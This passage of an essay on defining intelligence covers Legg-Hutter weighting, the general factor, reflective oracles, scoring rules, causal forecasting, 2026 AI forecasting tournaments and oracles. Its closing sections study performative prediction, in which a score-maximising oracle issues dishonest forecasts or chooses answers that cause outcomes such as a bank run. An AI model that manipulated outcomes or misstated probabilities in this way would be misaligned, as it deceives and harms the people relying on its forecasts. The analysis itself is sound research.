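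Now suppose the two arrangements with a single colour have a probability of one quarter each, and the other six share the remaining half equally. "Guess the colour of the second card" is now right two times in three, and the opposite rule one time in three. Legg and Hutter use this point to answer critics who say the theorems make universal intelligence impossible. They give environments unequal weights, so the theorems don't apply. Equal weights on an infinite list of environments couldn't add up to 1 anyway.

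This reply succeeds. The theorems show that one method can beat another on average only if the problems that suit it are given more weight, which does not mean that all agents are equally good in the world we live in. Occam's razor is a reasonable assumption about our world, but it could be wrong, and an examiner who wants a number also has to choose the machine on which simplicity is measured.

### Do abilities go together?

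A more practical reply is that weights matter little on real tasks, because agents that do well on some tend to do well on the rest. There is good evidence for this in humans. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across many kinds of mental test, and they call the common element the general factor, or g. Legg and Hutter report wide agreement that standard intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing, that a person's result is stable over time, and that it predicts academic performance. Matrices tests, like the one the bored child took, are among those most strongly correlated with g.

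Suppose the scores on any two tests have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Two examiners each average n equally variable tests and have no tests in common. The correlation between their averages is

(n × 0.3) / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.3)

The correlation between the two examiners' scores is 0.81 with ten tests each and 0.96 with 50. The examiners would rank people in nearly the same order, even though each gives zero weight to the other's tests. So when we compare people on ordinary mental tasks, we can say that one is more intelligent than another without specifying the weights.

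But a correlation found in one population of agents may not hold in another. Legg and Hutter make this point when they reject IQ tests for machines. A computer could contain separate programs for number series, shape puzzles and verbal analogies, get a respectable IQ and be "next to useless" at anything else. The adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs is a real example of an agent whose training made it an exception to the usual pattern.

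Factor analysis, the method psychologists use to find g, also works on the benchmark scores of AI models, but a large general factor would be harder to interpret in models than in people. Suppose testers compare models from five successive years. On each of two skills, the average score rises by 20 points a year, while models from the same year vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. Within any one year, the two skills are uncorrelated. If the testers pool an equal number of models from each year, the skills have a correlation of about 0.89, only because newer models are better at both. To find out whether the abilities are correlated apart from this trend, testers would have to compare models of similar age and size, and include tasks that developers had not targeted.

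Intelligence would still be conditional even if there were a strong general factor. Such a factor would show that many sets of weights give nearly the same ranking for these agents on tasks of this kind. That is often enough, but it doesn't cover opponents designed to exploit a weakness or agents unlike any in the sample.

### Opponents as complex as the agent

Legg and Hutter's definition sums over computable environments, which include games against programs such as KataGo and Tit for Tat. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore overstate their complaint that it excludes environments containing other intelligent agents. It does exclude games against AIXI, because no program can compute AIXI's moves. If two AIXIs meet, each gives zero weight to the true description of its situation, and no evidence can raise that weight.

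Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues explain why this matters in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). A forecaster who gives the truth any positive weight will almost certainly end up forecasting nearly as well as someone who knew it from the start. Economists call this a grain of truth. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if players in a repeated game have a grain of truth, and each plays a best response to her beliefs, their play comes close to an equilibrium. Two AIXIs lack a grain of truth, so neither result applies to them.

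Ordinary players can have the same problem. Suppose Ann and Ben each keep a list of policies that the other might be using. Ann's best response has to weigh the evidence for every policy on her list, so it may well be more complicated than any of them, and Ben may not have it on his list. If he adds it, his own best response changes, and Ann's list may no longer include it. To avoid this, each list must already contain the best responses calculated from the other.

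*Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out that simulation doesn't solve this. If two programs each simulate the other to predict what it will do, neither finishes. A perfect predictor would also allow a paradox, because a program could use it to predict its own action and then do the opposite.

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that avoids the paradox by sometimes answering at random. A program can ask it whether some program outputs 1 with probability greater than, say, one half, even if the program in question consults the same oracle. Suppose a program asks this about itself, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite answer either way would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the one it was asked about. The solution resembles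 the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, where both players randomise.

*Reflective Oracles* proves that such oracles exist as mathematical objects. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses them to define a class of environments that includes agents reasoning about that same class. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a Bayesian agent over this class has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other such agents "of equal power". *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the method and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Some of these oracles are "limit computable", meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though it may never be able to confirm that it has. These results show that equally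 powerful agents can consistently predict one another, but they do not provide a usable player.

Meulemans and colleagues also have each embedded agent predict its own actions along with its environment, using a single set of hypotheses about a universe that contains both the agent and everyone else. AIXI, by contrast, predicts only its environment and treats its own policy as outside it. As an alternative to the oracle, they prove that there is a universal predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor.

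This changes how an agent plays against a copy of itself. Suppose two copies play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, and each assigns probability p to the other making the same choice. If the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, it expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting, so it cooperates whenever p is above 5/7. On the more orthodox view, its choice has no effect on the copy's, so it should defect whatever p is. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential view, partly because it allows cooperation and partly because it suits predictive models that estimate conditional probabilities. Someone who rejects that view will say that the embedded agent is wrong to cooperate, even though two such agents score more than two orthodox ones.

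They prove that their agents come close to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs. These beliefs become accurate about what happens, but can remain wrong about moves that nobody makes. The agents still start with weights that favour simple universes, and these weights depend on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter's warning about bad initial weights applies to Bayesian agents in general, and presumably to these.

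## Prediction and control: two kinds of success

AIXI forecasts the outcome of every plan and then takes the first step of the best one. Once it has the forecasts, choosing a plan only requires picking the largest number from a list. One might conclude from this that intelligence is the ability to predict, and that anyone with perfect forecasts would play any game perfectly.

### Scoring a forecast

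To predict is to assign probabilities to possible observations, and we score a forecast by what we then observe. The simplest score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, but it encourages her to exaggerate. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 80 per cent. If she says so, she scores 0.8 on wet days and 0.2 on dry ones, an average of 0.68. If she claims to be certain of rain, she scores 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones, an average of 0.8. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a similar example on If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies their book, but they give the honest forecast an average of 0.64 because they leave out its score on dry days.

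They recommend the logarithmic score instead, which uses the logarithm of that probability. Since this is never above zero, it is easier to reverse the sign and call it a loss:

log loss = −log₂ (probability given to what happened)

| Forecast of rain | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Average loss if the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
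| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The honest forecast now has the lowest average loss, and a forecaster who claims certainty and is wrong can never make up the loss.

Other scores also encourage honesty. The Brier score, which many forecasting tournaments use, is the squared distance between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the logarithm because the total loss is the same however we divide up the questions. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a chance of 0.8, and gives wind a chance of 0.5 if it rains. Her chance for rain and wind together is then 0.4. If both occur, her loss on the combined question is 1.32 bits, which is the sum of her losses on the separate questions, 0.32 and 1.

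### Intelligence as prediction

Elon Musk has given the prediction view its widest publicity. According to the company blog Gapingvoid, Donald Trump reposted Musk's remark that the best definition of intelligence is the ability to predict the future. Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who turned to brain research, argued for a similar view in *On Intelligence* (2004). He thinks that the neocortex constantly predicts the next sensory input, which is why a person notices at once if someone has moved her doorknob by an inch. Hawkins considers behaviour only evidence of intelligence, since someone can be intelligent while lying in the dark, thinking.

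*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions using the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's criteria: closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, usefulness for further research, and simplicity. Defining intelligence as prediction does well on usefulness and simplicity. Chen's main argument for this definition is that goal-based definitions do not specify how an agent reaches its goals, and prediction fills that gap. The definition also fits intelligence tests, because a child who picks the missing piece in a matrices test is predicting how the pattern continues.

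Chen's argument can be stated more generally:

1. To act well is to choose the available act with the best consequences.
2. Knowing an act's consequences before choosing it is prediction.
3. So an agent that can predict the consequences of every act has only to pick the best.

This is persuasive about how much prediction can do, but calling a move "best" presupposes a goal. Suppose Ann, facing heaps of 2 and 1 in Nim, has an adviser who makes perfect forecasts. He tells her that if she removes the heap of 2, her opponent will take the last object. She still can't decide whether to do it, because she would win under misère rules, where whoever takes the last object loses, but lose under ordinary rules. If she asks him which move will make her win, her question already includes the goal.

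The goal can also enter less visibly, through the choice of training data. A program might play chess by predicting what a grandmaster would do in each position and making that move. Its designers chose to train it on grandmasters' games, even though they never gave it a ranking of outcomes. If the training games came from people who were trying to lose, equally accurate predictions would make it lose.

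Chen raises a related objection. Suppose two people both predict rain, but only one takes an umbrella. If intelligence is prediction, they are equally intelligent. Defenders of the prediction view could accept this, since the one without an umbrella may enjoy the rain. But if she hates getting wet and had an umbrella by the door, most people would say she did something stupid. Chen also points out that the definition would make systems that forecast weather and earthquakes intelligent, which few people accept.

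Chen therefore extends the definition of intelligence to the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". In one of his examples, two people both foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less olive oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune renting them out at harvest time. Their forecasts are the same, but only the second person thought of renting out presses.

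Chen calls the second ability "gainability" and divides it into thinking of possible acts and judging how good the resulting states would be. He has good reason to separate the first part from prediction. Someone who can predict how a televised chess game will continue can predict her own games just as well, but a move may not occur to her even if she could work out its consequences. A perfect forecaster who could consider every possible act would not need a separate ability to think of acts, but people and machines can consider only a few.

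Judging states reintroduces the goal. Chen admits that this makes intelligence partly subjective. Chen's example is an animal licking its wound, which looks intelligent to an observer who thinks licking helps and unintelligent to one who thinks it causes infection. The example is poor because a trial could settle whether licking helps, though not whether an outcome counts as a benefit. Chen's definition can't be applied until someone decides what counts as a benefit, so it is conditional, like the other definitions based on success.

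### Same forecasts, different destinations

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering, their word for control. They argue that two minds with the same information will make more similar predictions as they improve, because there is only one reality to check them against. If we train several programs to forecast what a webcam pointed at the sky will show next, the good ones will all predict blue, grey or black. Skilled steering does not converge like this, because two equally able generals on opposite sides of a war may want opposite results.

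Prediction has a goal too, although the contrast is real. Forecasting is a game in the broad sense, in which the moves are probabilities and the goal is a low loss. Good forecasters agree because they all accept that goal. Imagine a television presenter whose viewers are furious when it rains without warning but hardly mind carrying an umbrella for nothing. Her best policy is to exaggerate the chance of rain, and the better she gets at pleasing her viewers, the further her announcements will be from the true chances. We would say that she had stopped predicting, which shows that the word "prediction" already includes a particular goal, while "steering" leaves the goal open.

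Yudkowsky and Soares support their division with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, they take it to show that any agent that prefers some outcomes to others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had probabilities for what will happen and utilities for the outcomes. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices.) The probabilities can be more or less accurate, but the theorem does not limit what the agent can value.

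Their example of waste is Aesop's fox, who leaps for some grapes, fails to reach them and decides that they were probably sour. Suppose a rabbit that can jump higher then offers to fetch the grapes for almost nothing, and the fox refuses because he now thinks they are sour. If he wanted the grapes enough to leap, he should have paid the rabbit, and if he didn't, he wasted his energy leaping. Because he let his failure to get the grapes change his belief about how they taste, he loses something whatever his tastes are.

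Prediction and control are easier to separate in mathematics than in a working mind, because good predictions often depend on good control. A physicist who wants to predict how a material behaves may have to design an experiment, discover halfway through that she needs stronger magnets, and change her plans. Even deciding what to think about next requires some control. Some control skills are also useful for almost any goal. For example, a driving instructor can teach her pupils to drive without knowing where they will want to go.

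### Observation and intervention

A barometer's needle drops before a storm because low air pressure moves the needle and also brings bad weather. Suppose storms come on 20 per cent of days, and the needle stands low on 90 per cent of stormy days and 10 per cent of the others. When the needle is low, the chance of a storm is

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 69 per cent

and when it is high, the chance is just under 3 per cent. A sailor who wants good weather might therefore push the needle up with her finger. If she does this without looking at it first, the chance of a storm is still 20 per cent. If she saw that it was low, the chance is still 69 per cent, and she has spoiled a useful instrument.

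The needle's position predicts storms, but moving it changes nothing about the weather. Control requires a different kind of probability. In notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Pr(x | a) is the chance of an outcome x in cases where we observe a, while Pr(x | do(a)) is its chance if somebody steps in and brings a about. To control something well is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, calculated from the second kind:

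EU(a) = Σ Pr(x | do(a)) × u(x)

The log score may not show whether a forecaster knows these probabilities. A second sailor might believe that low needles cause storms. As long as nobody touches the needle, he makes the same forecasts as someone who understands barometers and gets the same score every day. They disagree only about what would happen if somebody moved it. So the claim that good predictors converge holds for what they observe, but they may never agree about acts that nobody tries. Someone would have to run an experiment to settle the disagreement.

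Forecasts about policy have the same problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer may be yes even if the Democrats do no harm, because a bad economy in 2026 could help them win and also last into 2027.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose the economy before the election is equally likely to be good or bad, and the result of the election has no effect on it. If the economy is bad, the Democrats win 80 per cent of the time and the economy is still bad a year later 70 per cent of the time. If it is good, they win 40 per cent of the time and it turns bad 20 per cent of the time. Then

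Pr(bad next year | Democrats win) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / 0.6 ≈ 53 per cent

and the same calculation for a Republican win gives about 33 per cent. Both forecasts are correct, but a voter who took the gap of 20 points as a reason to vote Republican would be pushing the needle.

The gap disappears if we compare only elections held in a bad economy, or only those held in a good one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests that AI systems could approximate a causal forecast by splitting the possibilities this way many times. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for a machine. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method depends on including every important common cause. It can also mislead if the forecaster splits the cases by something the election itself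 changes, such as the following year's tax rates.

Nobody can rerun an election to check a causal forecast, so researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, as often as they like, to measure the effect of the change.

### When the better forecaster is the worse guide

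Even when a decision doesn't affect the outcome being forecast, the forecaster with the better score may be less useful. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of day, with rain chances of 0.05, 0.15, 0.5 and 0.95. Carrying an umbrella lowers a person's utility by 1, and getting soaked lowers it by 10. Forecaster A can't tell the two driest kinds apart and gives both a chance of 0.10. Forecaster B can't tell the two wettest kinds apart and gives both 0.725. Each gives the correct chance for the other two kinds.

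| True chance of rain | A's forecast | B's forecast | Average cost to A's user | Average cost to B's user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.725 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | log loss 0.556 | log loss 0.648 | 1 | 0.875 |

An umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 0.1. B's user leaves hers at home on the driest days and loses 0.5 on average on those days, because she gets soaked on one in twenty of them. A's user hears "0.10" on both of the drier kinds of day, when carrying an umbrella and leaving it at home lead to the same average loss. The table assumes that she carries it. A has the better log loss and Brier score, but B's user loses less.

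B's error is large but does this user no harm, because she carries an umbrella whether the forecast is 0.5, 0.725 or 0.95. A's smaller error affects her more, because it falls in the range where her decision changes. B is as good for her as a forecaster who knows all four chances of rain exactly, since her loss would be 0.875 with either.

Other users should prefer A. The organiser of an outdoor concert can move it indoors for 8, and loses 10 if it rains on an audience outside, so she should move it when the chance of rain is above 0.8. With A's forecasts, she moves it only on the wettest days and pays 3.75 a day on average. With B's, she never moves it and pays 4.125. Neither forecast is a garbled version of the other, so by Blackwell's theorem each is better for some goals. Both are garbled versions of the exact chances of rain, so nobody would do worse with the exact chances.

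The log score combines the goals of a whole range of imaginary users, one for every number t between 0 and 1. Each user can pay her t for protection and loses 1 if it rains on her unprotected. She buys protection when the forecast chance of rain is above t. If we add up what all these users lose by following the forecast instead of knowing the weather in advance, weighting each user by 1/(t × (1 − t)), the total is exactly the log loss (with natural logarithms). The Brier score comes from weighting them all equally. Different honest scores can therefore rank imperfect forecasters differently. Choosing a score means choosing how to weight decisions, much as Legg and Hutter weight environments.

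Success and predictability can also diverge within one agent. In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) measure the information a situation shares with what comes next, as a fraction of all the information involved. Suppose a coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and nobody touches it. Its state now and its state a moment later each contain one bit of information, and they share one bit, so the fraction is one half, the highest possible without quantum effects. If an agent turns the coin over or leaves it, with equal probability, her choice adds a third bit. Somebody who sees only the result can't tell whether the coin began that way or she turned it, and the fraction drops to a third. In their simulations, Hafez and colleagues found a fraction of about 0.48 for a swinging double pendulum, which takes no actions, and 0.33 for a trained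 program controlling a running robot.

They then disturbed the robot in eight ways, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to its sensors. Their information measures detected 89 per cent of the disturbances, while monitoring the robot's reward detected 44 per cent. Hafez and colleagues see this as a reason to distinguish agency from intelligence. They define agency as the capacity to act on predictions, and think intelligence also requires an agent to learn, to monitor how well its learning works, and to change what it observes and does when the learning stops working. An early warning is valuable to an engineer, but someone who defines intelligence by success has no reason to judge the robot less intelligent because of a disturbance that never reduces its reward.

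### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston tries to explain prediction and action by a single principle. According to his theory, active inference, a brain works to keep its sensations unsurprising. Surprise is the log loss of a sensation under the brain's own model, though strictly the brain minimizes an upper limit on surprise that is easier to calculate. The brain can reduce a mismatch between prediction and sensation by changing the model or the world. If a woman expects to be warm but feels cold, she can revise her expectation or put on a coat, and Friston regards putting on the coat as making the prediction come true.

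Critics object that an animal could best avoid surprise by staying in a dark, silent room until it starved. Friston and his supporters reply that an animal's model includes expectations about the kind of life it leads. The animal expects to eat, so going hungry is surprising even in a dark, silent room.

Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 to being fed on any day and 0.1 to going hungry. A day with food then has a surprise of 0.15 bits and a hungry day 3.32. In the dark room the animal is always hungry, so its average surprise is 3.32. If it finds food on seven days in ten when it goes out, its average surprise outside is

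0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 3.32 ≈ 1.10

and it should leave the room.

This answers the objection, but only by changing what "prediction" means. A forecaster who had gone hungry in the room for twenty days would lower her probability of being fed there, and her log score would improve. Friston's animal has to keep expecting food, or it would have no reason to look for any. An animal with the two numbers reversed would be less surprised in the room than outside, and would stay. The two animals differ in what they want, but they may know equally well where the food is, so evidence about the world can't show that one of them has the wrong numbers.

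We can rewrite any utilities in this form by making the "expected" probability of each outcome proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. Then

−log₂ P(x) = constant − u(x)

so the act with the lowest average surprise is the act with the highest expected utility. The animal in the example behaves as if being fed were worth 3.17 more than going hungry. Friston's full theory also gives an act credit for the information it is likely to bring, which helps to explain curiosity, and neuroscientists may have good reasons to look for one mechanism that serves both perception and movement. But the goal is still there in the animal's expectations, and it would have to be different for an animal that wanted something else.

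### AI forecasters in 2026

If intelligence were simply prediction, we could measure it with a forecasting tournament. AI systems did very well in such tournaments in 2026, though how well is disputed. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that as of May a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters had led a team of the best bots in every comparison. It also casts doubt on many earlier claims that machines had caught up, because they came from "backtests", in which a model forecasts events that have already happened and may have seen the answers.

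In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. ForecastBench is the institute's own test and uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The superforecasters' forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with an old human record, and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute itself acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable with time.

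An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the cup covers only about four months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, gives the latest direct comparison. Ten Metaculus professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot in the individual results. On short-term questions, the best machines and the best people are now about equally good, and the evidence doesn't show which are ahead.

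Part of the machines' success may come from copying prediction markets. Some ForecastBench questions come from these markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60 per cent. Good Judgment points out that when the institute showed GPT-4.5 these prices, the model's forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. On market questions, 442 scored worse than the prices they had received, and none reliably beat them.

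Copying a good price is an excellent way to predict, but somebody who values a contract at 60 cents because that is its price expects no profit from buying it. Another trader may be a worse forecaster on nearly every question, but if she knows that one contract selling for 60 cents has an 80 per cent chance of paying out $1, she expects to make 20 cents on each one she buys, and she doesn't have to trade the others. Hindustan Times reports that the company whose bot came fifth in the Metaculus Cup had made 6 per cent since June by trading on its forecasts. A developer at Preseen, a company that missed the top five, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in the history of the market he used, so luck must have played a large part. Even without luck, though, a trader's results would depend on more than overall accuracy.

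*Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, suggests that the main challenge may now be working out how to use forecasts rather than making them accurate. Someone making a decision needs to know what would follow from each option, and AI systems seem to be weaker at predicting this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts it consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

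## Oracles: prediction without agency

An oracle is a system that answers questions or issues forecasts and takes no other action. The AI forecasters come close to this when they return a probability and leave the decision to someone else. If intelligence is success at goals, it seems that even a perfect oracle would have none:

1. Intelligence is success at achieving goals through action.
2. An oracle has no goals and takes no actions.
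3. So an oracle is not intelligent, however accurate its answers are.

### Laplace's demon and Cassandra

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every object, and can analyse all of it at once. To such an intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers called it Laplace's demon. The demon has no goals and takes no actions, yet "intellect" seems the right word for it, perhaps only because we assume it would act brilliantly if it got the chance.

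In Greek myth, Apollo gave the Trojan princess Cassandra the gift of prophecy, then cursed her so that nobody would believe her. She foresaw the fall of Troy and could not prevent it. Unlike the demon, she has a goal and she acts, since she warns people. But every policy open to her leads to the same result, so a clever player in her position would do no better than a foolish one. She fails because she lacks credibility, which is a resource, so her failure is not evidence that she lacks intelligence.

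Cassandra's story works only if her words, true or false, have no effect at all. If the Trojans believed the opposite of whatever she told them, she could save the city by falsely assuring them that the wooden horse was harmless.

### Forecasting as a game

The main objection to the argument is that its second step is false. Announcing a probability is an action, and the forecasting game has a goal, which is a low loss. The demon plays it perfectly, with a log loss of zero on every question. Under a conditional definition, the examiner supplies the goal, as she does when she grades a chess program, so the demon doesn't need to care about its score.

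The argument therefore shows only that an oracle may be effective in the forecasting game and in no other. Deep Blue was also effective in only one game, but forecasting questions can be about anything, including other games. If Ann asks a good oracle what will happen after each of her three available moves in Nim, she can play perfectly with no skill of her own. Together they make an effective player, though the oracle can't win at Nim alone because it isn't allowed to make moves.

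### What permission to bet adds

In betting, we can calculate what permission to act is worth. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and a bookmaker offers even odds, which imply a 50 per cent chance. A forecaster who announces 0.6 has an average log loss of 0.971 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for the bookmaker's 0.5, an advantage of 0.029 bits.

Now let her bet a fixed fraction f of her wealth on heads each time. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If we count growth in doublings, her average growth per bet is

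growth = 0.6 × log₂(1 + f) + 0.4 × log₂(1 − f)

John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how to maximise growth of this kind. Here the best fraction is 0.2, which gives a growth rate of 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029.

| Share of wealth staked | Growth per bet (bits) | What $100 becomes after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $100 |
| 20% | 0.029 | $749 |
| 50% | −0.049 | $3.34 |
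| 100% | minus infinity | $0 |

The growth rate equals the forecaster's advantage, and we can see why from a single bet. Staking 20 per cent of her money on heads has the same result as dividing all of it between the two sides, 60 per cent on heads and 40 per cent on tails, with each side paying double. Heads leaves her with 1.2 times her wealth and tails with 0.8 times. In both cases the multiplier is the probability she gave to what happened divided by the probability implied by the odds. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between her log score and that of the odds.

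An oracle that is not allowed to bet also scores 0.029, but it stays in the first row of the table. Being allowed to bet is not enough to do well, since the gambler who stakes half her wealth is nearly ruined even though all four rows use the same correct forecast. The best stake also depends on the goal. A player who wants to maximise her expected wealth should stake everything every time, which raises it by 20 per cent per bet, although she will almost certainly end up with nothing.

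### The box that does the opposite

The coin doesn't react to forecasts, but people and some machines do. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), the philosopher Jenann Ismael describes the extreme case, a box with a green light and a red light. When someone tells the box which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. A very simple program can do this. If Laplace's demon has to tell the box its forecast, the forecast will be false, even if the laws of nature fix everything that happens.

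Ismael's explanation is partly about physics. Laplace required his intellect to know the position of every item in nature, and no inhabitant of a universe can know that. However many facts an inhabitant collects, it cannot rule out an undetected influence. In relativity, some events that will affect tomorrow are too far away for any signal from them to have arrived today. Determinism therefore doesn't imply that anyone inside the universe could predict all of it.

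The rest of the problem comes from the forecast itself, and it remains even if the oracle knows exactly how the box works. The flash depends on the announcement, so the oracle must first predict what it will announce, and each prediction gives it a reason to announce something else. The problem disappears if the oracle keeps its forecast secret or somebody else talks to the box.

Announcing a probability hardly helps. Suppose the box flashes red if the announced chance of green is 0.5 or more, and green otherwise. The oracle's loss is then never below 1 bit, so it does no better than someone who knows nothing about the box. Yet the oracle completely controls the box, since it can produce a green flash by announcing a chance below 0.5.

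Ismael also considers the opposite kind of question, such as "What answer are you about to display?", to which any answer is true. If different answers have different side effects, an oracle with preferences could pick the answer whose effects it likes best without saying anything false. Ismael thinks human decisions work in much the same way. "I'm going to be sick" is an ordinary prediction, but a person who says "I'm going for a walk" helps make it true by deciding on it.

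### Forecasts that make themselves true

Everyday forecasts often lie between these extremes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Its example is a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a jam there.

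Suppose a trusted forecaster announces the chance of a bank run, and depositors react in such a way that any of three different forecasts would be accurate if announced.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance afterwards | Expected log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

All three forecasts are honest. A forecaster who wants only a good score will avoid 0.5, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. The expected score is the same for 0.1 and 0.9, but the choice between them decides whether the bank will probably survive. If the calming announcement left a risk of 0.15 instead of 0.1, its expected loss would be 0.61 bits, and the forecaster would expect a better score from forecasting 0.9 and causing a panic.

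The best-scoring forecast is often dishonest. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, with numbers filled in, announcing a probability p makes the true chance 0.7 + 0.2 × (p − 0.5). The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 0.75, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.188. If the forecaster announces 0.83 instead, the true chance rises only to 0.77, but her expected loss falls to 0.183 because the event becomes slightly more predictable.

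Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every score which normally rewards honesty has this defect in some situations. In their own version of the bank run, the chance of a run after an announcement p is

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

so the honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the log score, however, the best announcement is about 0.97, which produces a run about 94 per cent of the time. A forecaster who maximises her score therefore causes the run and also overstates its probability.

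Researchers who design scores have mostly assumed that forecasts cannot affect outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to McCarthy in 1956. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, a score can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the world reacts. But such a score has to penalize errors near some probabilities far more than errors near others. Paying a human forecaster this way might require offering millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no score can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest. Even where such a score exists, the forecaster still prefers one of the extreme honest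 answers to those in between. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a simpler class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate, but only within a particular model of yes-or-no forecasts.

Another approach is to stop rewarding the forecaster for the effects of her announcements. She announces a probability of a run, observes how often runs then occur, announces that frequency next time, and continues until the forecast and the frequency agree. Perdomo and colleagues call this end point performatively stable. With the formula above, a forecaster who starts below 0.6 ends up at 0.1, and one who starts above 0.6 ends up at 0.9. Her final forecast is honest and she never chose between the two outcomes, but her starting point still determined how likely a run became.

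### Accuracy or honesty

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) recounts that in 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people would react to them. In the 1950s, however, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence events and still match them on average. Perdomo shows that a forecaster who may randomise can find such forecasts efficiently, however people react. This works even for Ismael's box. If an oracle announces 0.50 or 0.49 at random with equal probability, the box will flash green half the time.

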